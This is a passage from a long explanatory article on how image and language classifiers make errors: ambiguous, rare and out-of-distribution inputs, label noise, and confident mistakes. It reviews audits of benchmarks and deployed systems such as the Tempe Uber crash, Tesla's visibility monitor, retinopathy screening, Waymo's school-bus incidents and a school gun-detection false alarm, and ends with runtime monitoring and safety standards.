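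A panel of five people reviewed the network's apparent errors, using other images of each class to work out what the class covered. In one case the network had answered "taxi" for a car whose only taxi-like feature was its yellow colour. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate, so the answer was right. Discussion also helped, because sometimes only one member had noticed the decisive detail.

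In 298 of the 676 cases, or 44%, the panel judged the network's answer correct or unclear, or found a fault in the recorded label. This left 378 mistakes and raised the network's accuracy to 97.9%. The panel sorted these mistakes into four categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | 64% | A wall clock; answer "sundial" |
| Object outside the label set | 14% | A chinchilla in a picture labelled "syringe"; answer "hamster" |
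| Misleading context | 14% | A desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer; answer "desktop computer" |
| Unusual member of its class | 8% | An odd-looking stove; answer "hamper" |

The panel called 41% of the mistakes major, meaning a person who knew the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. In one example, the network labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Yet on 1,000 images that people had also labelled, the network was slightly more accurate than the best person (97.8% against 97.4%). That person did better than the network on objects and worse on animals and plants.

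A second network, Greedy Soups, made each kind of mistake in proportions similar to the first network's. Before the panel reviewed its new answers, Greedy Soups appeared to correct 209 of the first network's 378 mistakes and make 170 that the first had avoided. About half of its 341 apparent mistakes were therefore on photographs that the first network also got wrong. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can thus classify noticeably different sets of photographs correctly.

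### Ambiguous, rare or unfamiliar?

All 378 photographs come from the same source as the training data, so a perfect OOD detector would accept every one. Sorting them into ambiguous and rare inputs is harder because the panel's categories describe what the network confused but not why.

Confusions between similar classes are the errors closest to ambiguity. If a photograph of a lizard hides the feature that separates an American chameleon from a green lizard, no classifier can do better than guess. But if the feature is visible and an expert would use it, the photograph is not ambiguous and the network has put its boundary in the wrong place. In other cases the class itself is vague, such as ImageNet's "bake shop", which covers both bakeries and baked goods. The 64% includes all three kinds of error. Most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, so collecting more images of a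 few troublesome classes would not remove many of these errors.

The chinchilla photograph belongs to ImageNet and has a valid label, "syringe", but the network apparently responded to the animal, for which it has no class. Rejecting the image as novel would be sensible, but an OOD benchmark would count that as a false alarm.

Unusual members of a class correspond to rare inputs and to the long tail in Feldman's argument. However, the panel judged what was unusual by eye and did not count similar training images. A stove that looks odd to a person may have many close matches in the training set. An input can also be rare without the panel classing it as unusual. For example, the network labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors "shovel", and the panel attributed the error to misleading context. The ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other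 hammer in the validation set was outdoors. The hammer was a rare input as well as one with a misleading background, so 8% probably understates the share of errors that rarity explains.

The "misleading context" category matches none of the three kinds of input. It is also partly a catch-all, because the panel used it for any answer that resembled neither the right class nor anything else in the picture.

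### Sorting errors without a panel

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do the panel's work and applied it to 962 networks. For each apparent error, the program tries explanations from the mildest to the most serious and stops at the first that fits:

1. The class definitions overlap, as when a network answers "tusker" for an African elephant.
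2. The answer names something else that is in the picture.
3. The answer and the right class belong to the same group of similar classes. The researchers drew up 161 such groups by hand.
4. The picture contains an object outside the label set that resembles the answer. The program looks for the answer's group among the ten most similar training images, then asks a second model whether the best name for the object is one that ImageNet lacks.
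5. The object is an unusual member of its class.
6. The answer names something that often appears together with the right class.

An error that passes through all six steps counts as a severe failure. The share of severe failures fell as accuracy rose, and among equally accurate networks it was lower for those trained on more data. The panel had found no significant difference in severity between its two networks, but those were close in accuracy and made only a few hundred errors each. The program also attributed up to 88% of the real errors on animals and plants to confusions of similar classes, but no more than 50% of those on manufactured objects, where misleading context was a more common cause.

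The program can miss rare inputs for two reasons. It stops at the mildest explanation, so a rare hammer mistaken for a shovel would count as a simple confusion if hammers and shovels shared a group. Its fifth step relies on the panel's annotations, so it cannot identify an unusual class member that the panel had not already marked.

### Categories without definitions

RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, contains 400,000 pages in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so reviewers had no labelling guide like the one ImageNet's reviewers used. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, derived definitions from the documents. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking every page.

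The audit found errors in 10.5% of the labels: 5.2% of pages fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different category and 1.5% fit more than one. The pages that fit no category are in effect new classes inside the training data, because every available label is wrong for them, and those that fit several are ambiguous. Part of the 10.5% depends on judgement. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the volunteers' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

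The errors were systematic. Only 1.5% of résumés had a faulty label, compared with 31.3% of letters, and 84% of the letters that the reviewers moved to another category were memos. The same mistakes recur in the training and test sets, so a network can learn them as if they were part of the task. Larson and Leach found that networks trained on these labels confidently predicted the wrong labels. Software that searches for label errors by looking for disagreement between a trained network and the label therefore misses them.

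If wrong labels are as common in the test set as in the whole collection, the model with the highest published accuracy, 98.8%, reproduces at least about two-thirds of them. A classifier that always chose the right category would disagree with the recorded label on the 3.8% of pages that are mislabelled, so it could score at most 96.2%. To reach 98.8%, a model must match the wrong label on at least 2.6% of pages. Memorisation may contribute, because 35% of test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set. A runtime monitor tested on this benchmark would score better by trusting these wrong answers than by flagging them.

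A placeholder page with the words "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" recurs in the dataset and has no correct label. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, 375 of them labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including 11 with a different label. A density threshold would accept the placeholder because the training set contains hundreds of copies.

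### Errors made with high confidence

Chow's rule works best if errors are concentrated where confidence is low. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) report enough detail to check this for a network that sorts plant photographs into 120 classes, such as "tomato mosaic virus". They rebuilt the data set so that no test image was a known duplicate of a training image. The compact version of the network, intended for phones, misclassified 252 of 16,363 test images, an accuracy of 98.46%.

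Of those errors, 82 had a confidence above 95% and 18 had a confidence above 99%. At 99%, the score of the chosen class is at least 4.6 higher than that of any other, so the image lies far from the fitted boundary as the scores measure it. (The distance in pixels may still be tiny, as adversarial examples show.)

Ahmed and Abbas also used separate validation images to set confidence thresholds, then applied those thresholds to the test set. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

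| Target coverage | Images declined | Errors among the answers given | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 252 | 1.54% |
| 98% | 344 | 95 | 0.59% |
| 95% | 848 | 51 | 0.33% |
| 90% | 1,653 | 47 | 0.32% |
| 80% | 3,318 | 42 | 0.32% |

Declining the least confident 2% of images removed 157 of the 252 errors, and declining the next 3% removed another 44. Lowering coverage further, from about 95% to 80%, discarded about 2,470 more answers but avoided only nine errors. These discarded answers were hardly more likely to be wrong than the ones kept. In the snout example, by contrast, every stricter threshold reduced the error rate.

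The errors that disappeared first are like the example of the cat half behind a sofa, and the 42 that remained are like the hairless cat. Some of the 42 may be correct predictions with wrong labels, since no plant specialist rechecked them. When the network is right and the label is wrong, the prediction tends to look like a confident mistake.

Converting the network into its final file introduced slight numerical differences, which changed its answer for six test images. Its confidence had been between 26% and 53% on all six, which supports the link between confidence and the fitted boundary. Differences this small probably wouldn't change a confident wrong answer, so running a slightly altered copy of the same network is a poor way to find confident errors.

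Language models can make an even larger share of their errors with high confidence. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether texts contained a hallucination, such as a false fact or an internal contradiction. Five were decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each, as an image classifier does. The sixth, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, is a general-purpose language model that stated its own probabilities. The 9,852 test items came from public data sets, but it is unknown whether they resemble the models' training data.

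| Judge | Verdicts with at least 90% confidence | Errors made with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 88% | 69% |
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 47% |
| clef | 25% | 10% |

A judge that is nearly always confident will make most of its errors confidently, so these shares exaggerate the difference between the models. For gpt-6-sol, the 12% of verdicts below 90% confidence accounted for 31% of the errors, so these less confident verdicts were about three times as likely to be wrong as the others. The ratio was about three for clef and two for gpt-6-luna. Across the five decision models, the AUROC of confidence for separating right verdicts from wrong ones averaged between 0.67 and 0.73, well below the 0.92 that Gogulapati obtained with a small image classifier.

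Even this moderate signal helped Liu and colleagues improve accuracy. They passed the texts on which the best decision model was least confident to another decision model. This raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on texts with and without a hallucination) by 1.9 to 3.3 points for false facts, fabrications and conflicts with a source text. It added at most 0.7 points for contradictions and violated instructions, the two tasks on which the decision models were most overconfident.

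### Subgroups that a broad label hides

Confident errors are especially dangerous when they are concentrated in one group of patients. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called large differences in performance within a single medical label "hidden stratification". They suggested three ways to look for it: labelling the test images in finer detail, searching the errors for a common feature, and using a clustering algorithm to find candidate groups.

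A well-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays with this label in a public collection show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, who may still need a diagnosis. The X-rays without a drain are not OOD, because the same hospital produced them with the same equipment, and the overall AUROC does not reveal the gap between the two groups.

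The plant network shows how a routine change can affect a subgroup while barely changing the average. Ahmed and Abbas first trained a larger network, which had an accuracy of 98.51%, and then the compact one, which had 98.46%, a difference that chance could explain. But for classes with "fruit" in their name, the average share of images classified correctly fell from 85.9% to 79.0%. Several of these classes have few training images. Diseased banana fruit, for example, has 51. Across all classes with fewer than 100 training images, the compact network recognised 87.3% of test images on average, compared with 98.7% for classes with at least 1,000.

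Ahmed and Abbas noticed the fruit group while looking through the errors, and they present it as a hypothesis to test on new data. Any subgroup found this way needs the same caution, because anyone who compares enough groups will find some on which the classifier does badly by chance. This is more likely with small groups, since a single error in a class with four test images lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points. Dividing the test set by an attribute chosen beforehand, as the skin-lesion test did with skin tone, avoids searching through many groups but can only expose groups that somebody thought to record.

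### Questions that people find easy

Current multimodal models, which answer questions about images and text, cover far more than a fixed list of classes, but they still make mistakes on simple material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The prompts form families of four close variants, and the same models averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently across variants and repeated tries.

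If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors occur at random, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. If it always failed on the same 3% of families, its consistent score would be 97%. The observed 86% is much closer to the random case. The five best models also got at least one answer right in every family, so most of their failures were not fixed gaps in ability. For such a model, the same question can be in scope on one try and out of scope on the next, and asking it again in different words may expose an error that isn't apparent from one confident answer.

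Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions with ambiguous items removed, also found consistent weaknesses in perception.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with questions about things that an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Reviewers discarded every question they could not agree on, and only 522 of 3,466 drafts remained. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Given how reviewers filtered the questions, ambiguity can explain few of the model's errors.

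Human accuracy varies with test conditions more than these comparisons suggest. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people 960 two-choice questions from existing benchmarks under controlled conditions. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before the question appeared, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they wanted. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people's accuracy in the first condition and six beat it in the second.

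On one question about a small detail, 13 of 14 models of the most common design answered correctly, but at most 40% of people did under any condition. The detail may have been too small to see on the participants' screens. People may therefore get an image wrong even when it isn't ambiguous, which is a reason for caution about any audit that relies on human judgment.

The two studies also differ on whether models fail together. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly when they had time, Kang and colleagues found only two that at least nine of the 11 strongest models missed, so a second model could catch many errors on questions like these. On Guo and colleagues' harder questions, when five or more models failed, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

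### Testing a suspected cause

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by apparent cause. In 53% the model misread something visible, in 41% it missed something the scene implied, and in 5% it drew the wrong conclusion from correct observations. These labels are informed guesses, and to confirm one, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and see whether the errors go away, as Feldman and Zhang did when they removed memorised images from the training set.

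Guo and colleagues ran one such test by giving models software tools to crop and re-examine the images. Across 388 questions and four combinations of model and software, failures fell from 944 to 759. Failures from a missed visual cue fell from 154 to 110, which suggests that many of them came from not looking closely enough. Failures in which the model mistook overlap in a flat picture for alignment in space barely changed, from 102 to 101. The tools also made some models reason for much longer, so closer inspection may not explain all of the improvement.

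Experiments can also uncover faults that an audit of errors would miss. Most RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code from the lawsuits that made the documents public. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of these codes alone, and it reached 69% accuracy. When they erased the codes from the pages, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 points. An audit would have missed this reliance on the codes because they had mostly helped the model give right answers.

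Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 ImageNet validation images also appear in the training set, every time with a different label. To test the effect of these contradictory labels, they removed the training copies and retrained a ResNet-50. Its agreement with the recorded labels of those images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, but its accuracy rose only from 80.1% to 82.1% when every valid label was counted as right. The copies had mainly changed which of several acceptable labels the network chose.

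## Deployed systems: driving, medicine and security screening

Accident investigators can often reconstruct what a deployed system did second by second, but they seldom publish what its training data contained. Readers can then only infer whether the input was ambiguous, rare or out-of-distribution. The record of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is detailed enough to show how much they can infer without that information.

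### Classifications that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software classified her and predicted her path.

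The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", which meant unknown. It predicted each object's path from the positions where the sensors had already detected it and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
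|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
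| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The sensors detected the woman in good time and reported no faults. But each time the system relabelled her, it discarded the earlier positions that showed she was walking steadily across the road. It expected her to travel along her lane when it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, and to stay put when it labelled her an unknown object.

Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB attributes both the missing label and the wrong prediction to a design that did not consider jaywalkers.

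The "other" class was a form of novelty rejection, because the software did not assign the object to a known class. But the software handled unknown objects unsafely, treating them as stationary and ignoring them unless they were directly in the car's path, so an OOD detector that moved more objects into "other" would not have helped.

At 2.5 seconds before impact, the woman was about 48 metres away and the car could still have stopped, since a full stop from 43 mph takes about 40 metres within the software's braking limits. The software did not recognise an emergency until she was about 22 metres away. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

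The classifier was only part of the cause of the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB's explanation rests on the system's design, although the changing labels would also fit training data with too few people pushing bicycles. Jaywalkers were familiar on these roads. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

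A monitor that counted label changes could have raised an alarm by 2.6 seconds before impact, when there was still room to stop. To do so, it would have had to link the successive labels to one object, and the software discarded that information. The record doesn't show how often labels changed harmlessly, so such a monitor might also have raised many false alarms.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested the changes only on a crash Uber already knew about, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a different one.

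### When the sensor cannot see enough

Some systems already have a runtime monitor for poor images. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a camera-based driver-assistance system, has one that is meant to detect when the camera images are too poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether that monitor is defective.

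NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's visibility monitor did not detect the poor visibility, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's replies. In these, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. There may be other crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

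NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter to Tesla, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common. If Tesla's training data contain many images taken in these conditions, a density threshold would accept similar images as familiar, even though they are hard to classify because they don't show the vehicle ahead clearly. This is an inference, since NHTSA describes conditions on the road and not the images that Tesla trained on.

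The letter also includes questions about how long the monitor takes to detect each condition after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. AUROC and FPR@95 do not measure this delay. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so a correct warning can come too late.

Medical images can lack information too. Several companies sell AI systems that look for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The field study *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared one such system with human graders at a community health centre in India. The graders could not grade 50 of the 686 eyes, while the AI declined to grade four. The reported rates imply that the AI accepted every eye the graders could grade and 46 of the 50 they could not.

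Of the 50 ungradable eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens in front of the retina. None of the four eyes that the AI declined had cataracts. Cataracts are common among older people, so an OOD detector might accept these photographs as familiar even though they show too little of the retina to grade.

Other systems warn the user about a poor image but still give a result. The system tested in Dominica for *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* grades every photograph, whatever its quality, and separately prompts the user to retake a poor one. In an Indian study, *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, the AI flagged poor image quality for six of the eight people whose photographs doctors could not grade, but gave a result for all eight. The researchers suggest that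 an AI may detect signs of disease that people can't see in a poor image. They could not check this, and they recommend referring anyone whose photograph the AI flags.

Published accuracy figures often leave out ungradable images. A review, *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, found that most studies excluded images that human graders considered ungradable. A more recent field test in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, also assessed accuracy on gradable cases. Clinics also need to know how the AI handles ungradable images, which these figures don't measure.

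### Errors that recur in one group or situation

The system in the Indian health centre also made errors on clear photographs. Graders found diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, in 34 eyes. The AI reported it in 11 eyes, nine of them correctly, so it missed 25 of the 34. Its image-quality check had accepted every gradable eye, so it did not flag any of these errors. The system did better on retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist, finding about 86 of 109 affected eyes.

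The cause is unclear. The AI may have had few training examples of macular edema, or its threshold for reporting the condition may have been too high. A developer could tell the two apart by checking whether the missed eyes still received higher scores than healthy ones. If they did, a lower threshold would catch more of them without any retraining. (The study also reports that the AI detected 99.6% of retinopathy of any grade, which is hard to reconcile with its count of 124 cases for the AI and 189 for the graders.)

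Studies can leave out an entire group of patients. In the earlier Indian study, the AI did not recognise laser scars as a sign of retinopathy in treated patients with no active disease. The researchers note that other studies exclude patients who have had laser treatment, so those studies cannot show whether other systems make the same error. They argue that the error matters little in primary care, where few such patients would come for screening. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the error, as with chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

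On the road, the same error can recur because a fleet meets the same situation repeatedly. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis have passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. When the regulator NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, so a situation that arises once in a million miles would come up about twice a week. NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

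Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and reported no collisions in its recall filing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that eleven months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

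The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem. They do not show that it made the problem worse, because mileage may have grown and people may have become more likely to report incidents. A count of incidents also cannot show whether the cars failed to recognise the buses or recognised them and drove on. Investigators know the sequence of events in one case.

### When a person checks the answer

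On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote human assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past.

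The car had already stopped, which was safe, and had in effect used a reject option by deferring to a human assistant. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car passed the bus. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed it. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not establish why the car needed help or why the assistant answered incorrectly.

When a reviewer handles the cases a classifier declines, the reviewer's errors count toward the total. In the snout example, Chow's rule at 90% confidence declines 52% of animals, and the classifier would have misclassified 27% of those. Sending them to a reviewer reduces the total error only if the reviewer gets fewer than 27% of them wrong. A reviewer who is wrong on 10% would reduce the overall error rate from 15.9% to 7.0%, and most of the remaining errors would be the reviewer's. Declined cases are harder than average, so a reviewer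 may be less accurate on them than usual.

In Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers were right but their decision did not stop the response. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

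- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The school's principal reports the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on the student. He later said he had wondered whether he was about to die, ABC17 News reported.

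The principal did not know that the safety staff had cancelled the alert. She had opened the image from a text message and enlarged it, and the state's inspector general for education warned that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text. The inspector general found that 15 people had received the notification, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. The school system had meant the principal's copy only for information, but nothing prevented her from acting on it.

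Explanations of the false alarm differ. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way the student held it. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand, not the bag, had triggered the alert. Testing these explanations would require changing one feature of the image at a time and rerunning the detector. Neither explanation involves the training data. A student holding a snack is a common sight on a school camera, so an OOD detector would probably have accepted the image.

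The student is Black, and his family believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Banner attributes this finding to the software's focus on moving objects, regardless of race or gender. But a detector that receives no information about race can still raise more false alarms for one group, for instance if it is worse at distinguishing dark objects against dark skin. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

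### The alarm burden

A monitor in a moving car checks far more familiar frames than unfamiliar ones. At ten frames a second, it checks 36,000 frames an hour. The threshold used for FPR@95 rejects 5% of familiar frames, which would cause about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could reject no more than about 0.003% of familiar frames.

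Few of these alarms would be useful. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of familiar frames wrong, and the monitor flags half of those errors and 5% of the correctly classified frames. It would then raise about 1,960 alarms an hour, 180 of them for real errors, so a driver who responded to every alarm would be interrupted needlessly about ten times out of eleven.

Catching even half of a classifier's errors on familiar inputs is difficult. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) tested monitors that check for unusual activity inside a network. They set each monitor to accept 90% of correctly classified familiar images, which would mean about 3,600 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. On German traffic signs, the best monitor caught 50% of the misclassified familiar images. It caught 75% of photographs from CIFAR-10,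 which show no traffic signs.

The monitors did worse when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. The best caught 24% of the errors on familiar images, and one caught only 5%. Random alarms on a tenth of the images would have caught 10%.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, requiring three consecutive alarms would cut 1,800 false alarms an hour to about 4.5. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so whatever triggers one alarm often triggers the next, and the real reduction is smaller. Waiting for three frames also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres. During Uber's one-second delay in Tempe, which was also meant to avoid false alarms, the car travelled about 19 metres.

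Lower speed makes the trade-off easier. After the crash, Uber limited its tests to 25 mph and reported no increase in false alarms when it removed the delay. The NTSB report does not address whether this would hold at 45 mph.

Gun detection has the same problem, though it produces far fewer alarms per image. Baltimore County's system monitors more than 7,000 cameras, or 9,500 by the inspector general's count. It has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Guns in schools are so rare that most alarms are false even when the false-alarm rate is very low. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would nearly always be right, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

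### Choosing a response

Each kind of failure needs a response that addresses its cause.

| Failure | Documented example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error with no warning | Missed macular edema | A second test that does not rely on the classifier's confidence |
| Labels that change between frames | The Tempe crash | Keep the tracking history and slow down until the label settles |
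| Missing information | Glare on the road, cataracts | Another sensor, a new photograph or a referral |
| Repeated error on one group | Laser-treated eyes | New training data, followed by a test on that group |
| Needless alarm | The bag of chips | Review before anyone acts, with a cancellation that stops the response |

Adding a sensor helps only if the existing ones lack the necessary information. NHTSA has asked Tesla for material about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The car in Tempe, by contrast, had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and detected the woman more than five seconds before hitting her.

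That car had a second system that could brake independently, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's software switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results might have been worse.

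The safe fallback depends on what the system is doing when it becomes uncertain. A clinic can refer a patient whose photograph is unclear, though this means an extra appointment. A car that has stopped for a school bus can stay where it is. Waymo could require two remote assistants to agree before the car drives on. This would add little more than a delay, but two people watching the same video may make the same mistake. A car moving at 45 mph has no equally simple option. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the car has to start slowing while the evidence is still uncertain.

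Adding training data is a suitable fix for errors that recur in one recognisable group, but the data take time to collect and do not help the current patient or pedestrian. The developer must also test the new classifier on that group. Waymo's recall shows why, since further incidents occurred in a known situation that a software update was meant to fix.

Developers also have to decide how to divide their effort between unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones. In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) argues that the risk from OOD inputs depends on how many inputs a system processes as well as on how often outliers occur. A single outlier can be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one input in a million is an outlier and outliers arrive independently, a clinic that screens 1,000 eyes has a 0.1% chance of meeting one. A car camera that records 36,000 frames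 an hour has a 3.5% chance in its first hour and will probably meet one within 20 hours.

Yet Vasiliuk also finds that errors on familiar inputs often account for most of the total risk on popular image benchmarks. Once a system handles outliers adequately, further effort is better spent on familiar inputs. This agrees with the results of Guérin and colleagues, whose simulated perfect OOD detector accepted every familiar input that the classifier got wrong.

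### What safety standards ask for

In its 2019 report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB noted that NHTSA had no required safety standards for automated driving systems and no tests for a minimum level of performance. NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed 12 safety elements, including how a system detects and responds to objects and how it falls back to a safe state. The guidance was voluntary and gave developers few specifics.

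Another of the 12 elements is the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which a system is designed to work. Checking that a car is inside this domain does not test whether its camera images resemble the training data. The Tempe car was within its domain when it hit a pedestrian whom it could not classify. It was on a mapped route and a dry road, below its 45 mph limit, and Uber allowed testing at night.

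In the United States, the demand for monitoring has come partly through defect investigations. The monitor in the Tesla case checks input quality, so even if it worked perfectly, it could miss confident errors on clear images.

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when no component has broken. It applies both to a camera blinded by glare and to a classifier that mislabels an ordinary pedestrian. Developers who follow the standard try to find and reduce such hazards, but they choose which monitor to use.

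Aviation guidance is more explicit. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for monitoring of inputs, to check that they stay within the range and distribution for which the developer has established performance, and monitoring of outputs against performance limits. These are close to OOD monitoring and error monitoring, although a wrong answer can still lie within the permitted limits.

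In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to report how an AI medical device performs in relevant groups of patients, and encourages them to plan how they will monitor its performance after release. Such monitoring could reveal that a screening system misses most cases of macular edema, but only after the system has given many patients the wrong result.
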